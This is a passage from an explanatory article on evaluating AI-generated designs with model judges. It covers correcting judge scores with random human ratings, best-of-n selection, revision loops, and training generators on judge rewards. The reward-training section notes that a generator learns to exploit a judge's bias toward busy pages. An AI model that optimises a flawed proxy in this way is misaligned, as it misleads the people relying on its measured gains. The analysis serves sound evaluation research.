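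The correction can be more precise. Let *H* be people's average on the *n* shared designs, *J*_n the judge's average on the same designs, and *J*_N its average on all *N*. The corrected average is then *H* + (*J*_N − *J*_n). If the shared designs happen to be better than usual, *J*_n will tend to be higher than *J*_N, and the term in brackets lowers people's average to compensate. A weak judge is a poor guide to whether the sample was lucky, so its adjustment should count for less. Adding a weight *b* gives:

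estimate = *H* + *b*(*J*_N − *J*_n)

Let *s*_H and *s*_J be the standard deviations of people's and the judge's scores, and *r* their correlation on single designs. The variance of *H* is *s*_H²/*n*. The variance of the bracket is *s*_J²(1/*n* − 1/*N*), and its covariance with *H* is −*r* *s*_H *s*_J(1/*n* − 1/*N*). The variance of the estimate is therefore:

*s*_H²/*n* + (*b*²*s*_J² − 2*b* *r* *s*_H *s*_J)(1/*n* − 1/*N*)

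This is smallest when *b* = *r* *s*_H/*s*_J. Substituting that value gives:

(*s*_H²/*n*) × [1 − *r*²(1 − *n*/*N*)]

Human ratings alone would have a variance of *s*_H²/*n*, so the combined estimate is as precise as this many human ratings:

*n* / [1 − *r*²(1 − *n*/*N*)]

With 200 human ratings, 2,000 judge scores and a correlation of 0.6, this comes to 200 / (1 − 0.36 × 0.9), or about 296. At a correlation of 0.9, it comes to about 738. At 0.3, it is only 218, so the agency would lose little by ignoring the judge.

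The weight matters most for weak judges. If the judge's scores and people's ratings have the same spread and a correlation of 0.4, subtraction with *b* = 1 is only as precise as 169 human ratings, which is worse than using the 200 ratings alone. Extra judge scores soon add little. At a correlation of 0.6, having the judge score 20,000 designs instead of 2,000 raises the equivalent number of human ratings only from 296 to 311. The agency would gain more by collecting 20 more human ratings.

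These figures apply to the average over all 2,000 designs. Each of the four generators has only 50 human ratings, which, combined with the judge's scores, are as precise as about 74 human ratings if the judge's scores and people's ratings have a correlation of 0.6. The agency should correct the judge's scores separately for each generator, because they may be too high for one and too low for another. It should also choose 50 briefs and have people rate all four generators' designs for each, so that an easy brief helps every generator equally.

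Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations to find when the correction is worthwhile. Based on the results, Arawjo recommends aiming for an *r*² of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and dropping the judge if *r*² is below 0.2. Four of the six models that Orwig and Beaty tested on AI-generated images reach 0.4. Arawjo also recommends 30 or more human-rated items for each condition, such as each generator, and treats 15 as the minimum.

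A judge's scores can still need correcting when they agree closely with people's. In one of Arawjo's examples, which uses simulated data, a new prompt improves written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also makes it shorter, and the judge favours longer feedback. Over 60 items, the judge scores the new version 0.08 points lower, even though its agreement with people looks excellent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83. After correction with human ratings for just 15 items in each version, the new version is an estimated 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. A judge that favours busy pages could similarly underrate a generator with a plain style.

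With ratings on a scale, uncorrected scores led to the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because even a slight bias is statistically significant when a judge makes little random error.

### Why the sample must be random

The correction assumes that the judge's average error on the shared designs is close to its average error on all the designs. Suppose half of the 2,000 pages are standard templates, which the judge scores one point too high, and half are hand-drawn, which it scores correctly. Its overall average is then half a point too high. If the agency lets raters choose which pages to score, and 160 of the 200 they pick are hand-drawn, the measured error will be only 0.2 points. The corrected average will still be 0.3 points too high, and its narrow interval will make it look more accurate than it is.

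Rating only the designs that the judge is unsure about, or only those that passed the screen, causes the same problem. An agency that wants more human ratings of doubtful designs can sample them at a higher rate, as long as it records the rate and gives their ratings proportionally less weight. For example, if doubtful designs are four times as likely to be chosen as other designs, each of their ratings should count a quarter as much.

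The designs used to improve the judge's prompt can't also be used to measure its error. The new prompt will fit those designs better than others, so the measured error will be too small. Arawjo counts even reading a few disagreements and adjusting the prompt's wording as tuning.

### Checking again after a change

A small change to a prompt can alter a model's judgments. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, the interface study in which GPT-5.4 proved lenient, three people with engineering experience assessed 43 recommendations for improving websites. When the researchers added one sentence telling GPT-5.4 to judge conservatively, its kappa with the human majority rose from 0.40 to 0.48. GPT-5.5, a newer model, had a kappa of 0.591.

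With 43 recommendations, a rise of 0.08 means that only about two verdicts changed. If the researchers tested the sentence on the same recommendations that had revealed the leniency, some of the gain may be luck. They also compare the judge with a human kappa of 0.724, but the three people reached that level only after discussing their answers. Before the discussion, their kappa was 0.38. The judge worked alone, so it shouldn't be expected to match the later figure. The study gives good reason to try such an instruction but shows little about how much it would help elsewhere.

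An evaluator can test a new judge or prompt cheaply by running it on stored designs that people have already rated. New generators and new kinds of brief need fresh human ratings, because testing on the old designs can't show whether a judge is biased towards a style that none of them had. A judge may also stop being worth using. Rajasekaran, writing for Anthropic, reports that after an upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, the evaluating agent became "unnecessary overhead" on tasks that the generator now handled well alone, though it still helped with harder ones.

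### Picking the best of several designs

So far the judge has only measured designs. When it also decides which designs survive, its own scores will exaggerate the improvement.

Suppose a generator makes 16 pages for the pottery studio and the judge picks the one it scores highest. Put the judge's scores for such pages on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and do the same with people's ratings. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 16 averages 1.77. With a correlation of *r*, a page's human rating is:

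human rating = *r* × judge's score + a remainder

The remainder averages zero and is unrelated to the judge's score, so choosing by that score doesn't raise it. The chosen page's judge score averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so at a correlation of 0.5 its human rating averages 0.5 × 1.77, or about 0.88 standard deviations above the mean.

| Pages to choose from | Gain in the judge's scores | Gain in people's ratings |
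| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 |

The gain of 0.88 is still worth having. If a voter's ratings correlate with the judge's at 0.5, the voter will prefer the chosen page to a randomly drawn one about 74% of the time. A hundred blind comparisons between chosen and random pages would be more than enough to confirm a gain of that size. But the correlation has to be measured on pages that one generator made for one brief, not on a mixture of pages from strong and weak generators.

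For a single client, it is better to have the judge suggest a shortlist. If the studio owner picks a favourite from the judge's top four, the expected gain in the owner's rating is about 1.5 standard deviations, again with a correlation of 0.5, compared with 1.77 if the owner looks carefully at all 16.

### Revision loops

In a revision loop, the judge's critique goes back to the generator, which tries again. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (Sansford, Law and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Amazon for web pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 critiqued each page from a picture of it, and a second model used the critique and the code to write instructions for a revision. After each of three rounds, a model judge scored the page from 1 to 10 on four criteria, two from the picture and two from the code.

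| Version, with a small open model as generator | Average score | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft | 5.24 | |
| One revision without a critique | 5.32 | 1.5% |
| First revision with a critique | 5.56 | 6.2% |
| Third revision with a critique | 5.69 | 8.7% |
| Highest-scoring version of each page | 6.17 | 17.8% |

The second and third rows are good evidence that the critique helped, at least by the judge's scores, because another attempt without it gained much less. The 17.8% in the paper's summary deserves less weight because it uses the highest-scoring version of each page. The same judge's scores were used to choose that version and to measure the improvement, so part of the figure comes from selection. On 200 pairs with a clear winner, the judge had agreed with human voters on 69.5% and disagreed on 22%, with ties on the rest. No human raters assessed whether the revised pages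 were better.

In Anthropic's experiment, one person, Rajasekaran, looked at the revised pages, knowing which version was which. The evaluating agent's scores generally rose and then levelled off. Later pages were usually better as a whole, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred one from the middle of a run to the last. The pages also became more complicated from round to round. In one run, the generator spent nine rounds on a polished dark page for a Dutch art museum. In the tenth, it replaced that page with a three-dimensional gallery with paintings on the walls and doorways between rooms.

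Even the first pages, made before any critique, were better than pages made without the grading criteria in the generator's prompt. Anyone measuring a loop's benefit should therefore compare the loop with a single attempt that has the criteria in its prompt and costs far less.

The agents in Stewart and colleagues' runs also overshot. After the judge rewarded a phone stand for having thinner branches, the agents kept reducing the material, from 15% of the available space to 2%, until too little remained for a branching structure. Six of the ten runs still produced at least one stand that satisfied the designer, compared with one of ten when the researchers removed the pictures and the history of earlier attempts. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the judge, because the researchers removed several kinds of information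 at once.

A common safeguard is to discard any revision that scores lower than the version before it. *GameUIAgent* (2026), which designs game interfaces, does this with a separate critic model. Its results suggest that revision stops helping once designs are so good that the critic can't tell them apart. The safeguard only prevents declines that show up in the critic's scores, so an evaluator should keep every version and show people the first, the last and the highest-scoring one in random order.

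People can also steer the loop themselves. In *GUIDE* (2026), designers gave feedback on generated screens, and the system learned their preferences from it. The same designers later chose screens from their own adjusted generator in 61.5% of the comparisons where they had a preference, a modest gain.

### The judge as a training reward

Developers can use the judge's scores to train the generator. In *WebGen-R1*, a small model makes 16 websites for each request. Sites that fail structural checks or don't build get zero, and GPT-4o scores the looks of the others from 0 to 5, with small bonuses for running without errors and for showing the planning in the required format. Training then makes each site more or less likely according to:

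(its score − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

This works like repeatedly picking the best of 16, with the generator changing slightly each time. If a judge scores everything one point too high, subtracting the group's average removes the error. Subtracting the average doesn't remove a bias toward busy pages, so the generator learns to make busy pages.

After training, 95.9% of the model's websites displayed without errors, up from 30.6%. This result is convincing because software can check it. The average score for looks rose from 2.73 to 3.94, slightly above every larger model in the test, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.90. But GPT-4o gave these scores and had also judged the websites during training. Three developers' ratings of 101 websites correlated with the reward at 0.76, so the reward did reflect human opinion, but this doesn't show whether people would rank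 the trained model first.

*Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* had people judge its small trained model, AesCoder. On 100 pairs of pages, AesCoder won more than 55% of comparisons with each of two larger open models and nearly 50% against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which is impressive for its size. However, AesCoder had first learned from hundreds of thousands of examples written by stronger models, and people didn't compare it with the version from before the reward training. The estimate that reward training added about four points out of 100 for looks comes from a model's scores, as do the gains of about three points that Gopal and colleagues got with DesignSense.

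Two studies give more direct evidence from people. *See2Refine* (2026) used feedback from an image-reading model to train another model to design signals for the outside of vehicles, such as animated eyes and light bars. Eighteen people rated the results about 8% higher on average than those of the untrained model, although commercial models still scored higher. In *UI2Code^N* (2025), people judged a model's interface edits to be substantially better after it was trained with visual comparisons. The study's judge model ranked the competing models in the same order as people did, but its scores for single designs had a correlation of only 0.65 with people's scores. Interface edits are easier to score than designs for an open brief like the pottery studio's because each edit has an instruction to follow.

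Together, these results make it likely that training on a judge's scores can make designs look better to people, especially when the generator starts with obvious faults. They provide less evidence of how far the scores can rise before people stop seeing any difference.

### Whether the designs become alike

A small bias can remove much of the variety in a set of designs. Suppose people like bold and tidy pages equally, and a generator makes eight of each for every brief, but the judge scores the tidy ones one standard deviation higher on average. Comparing one bold page with one tidy page, the judge would pick the tidy one 76% of the time. Its top choice from all 16 would be tidy almost nine times out of ten, so an agency that used this judge for 50 clients would send out about 45 tidy pages.

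There is little direct evidence. Rajasekaran noticed pages converging when the criteria mentioned museum quality, but also saw an unconventional design, the gallery with doorways. None of the training studies asked people how many distinct designs they saw before and after training. An evaluator can ask this by repeating the one-sheet test for ten unrelated businesses with each version of the generator, without telling people which version made which designs.

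### Which judge for which purpose

| Purpose | Which judge to use | What to check | What to report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debugging one design | Software for measurable faults and a model judge for a critique, with a person deciding what to change | Whether each remark is true of the page, and whether people prefer the repaired version | The faults found and repaired |
| Ranking generators | A model judge for all designs, and people for a random share with the same briefs for every generator | The judge's average error and its correlation with people, separately for each generator | Corrected averages with intervals, the number of human ratings, how the sample was drawn, and the judge's exact version and prompt |
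| Choosing for a client | A model judge for a shortlist of about four, and the client or the client's audience for the final choice | Whether people prefer shortlisted designs to randomly drawn ones | How many designs the generator made, and people's votes on the shortlist |
| Training a generator | Software and a model judge for the reward, and people for the final test | Blind votes between designs from before and after training, and the number of distinct designs across briefs | The human win rate with its interval, the share of designs that pass the checks, and any loss of variety |
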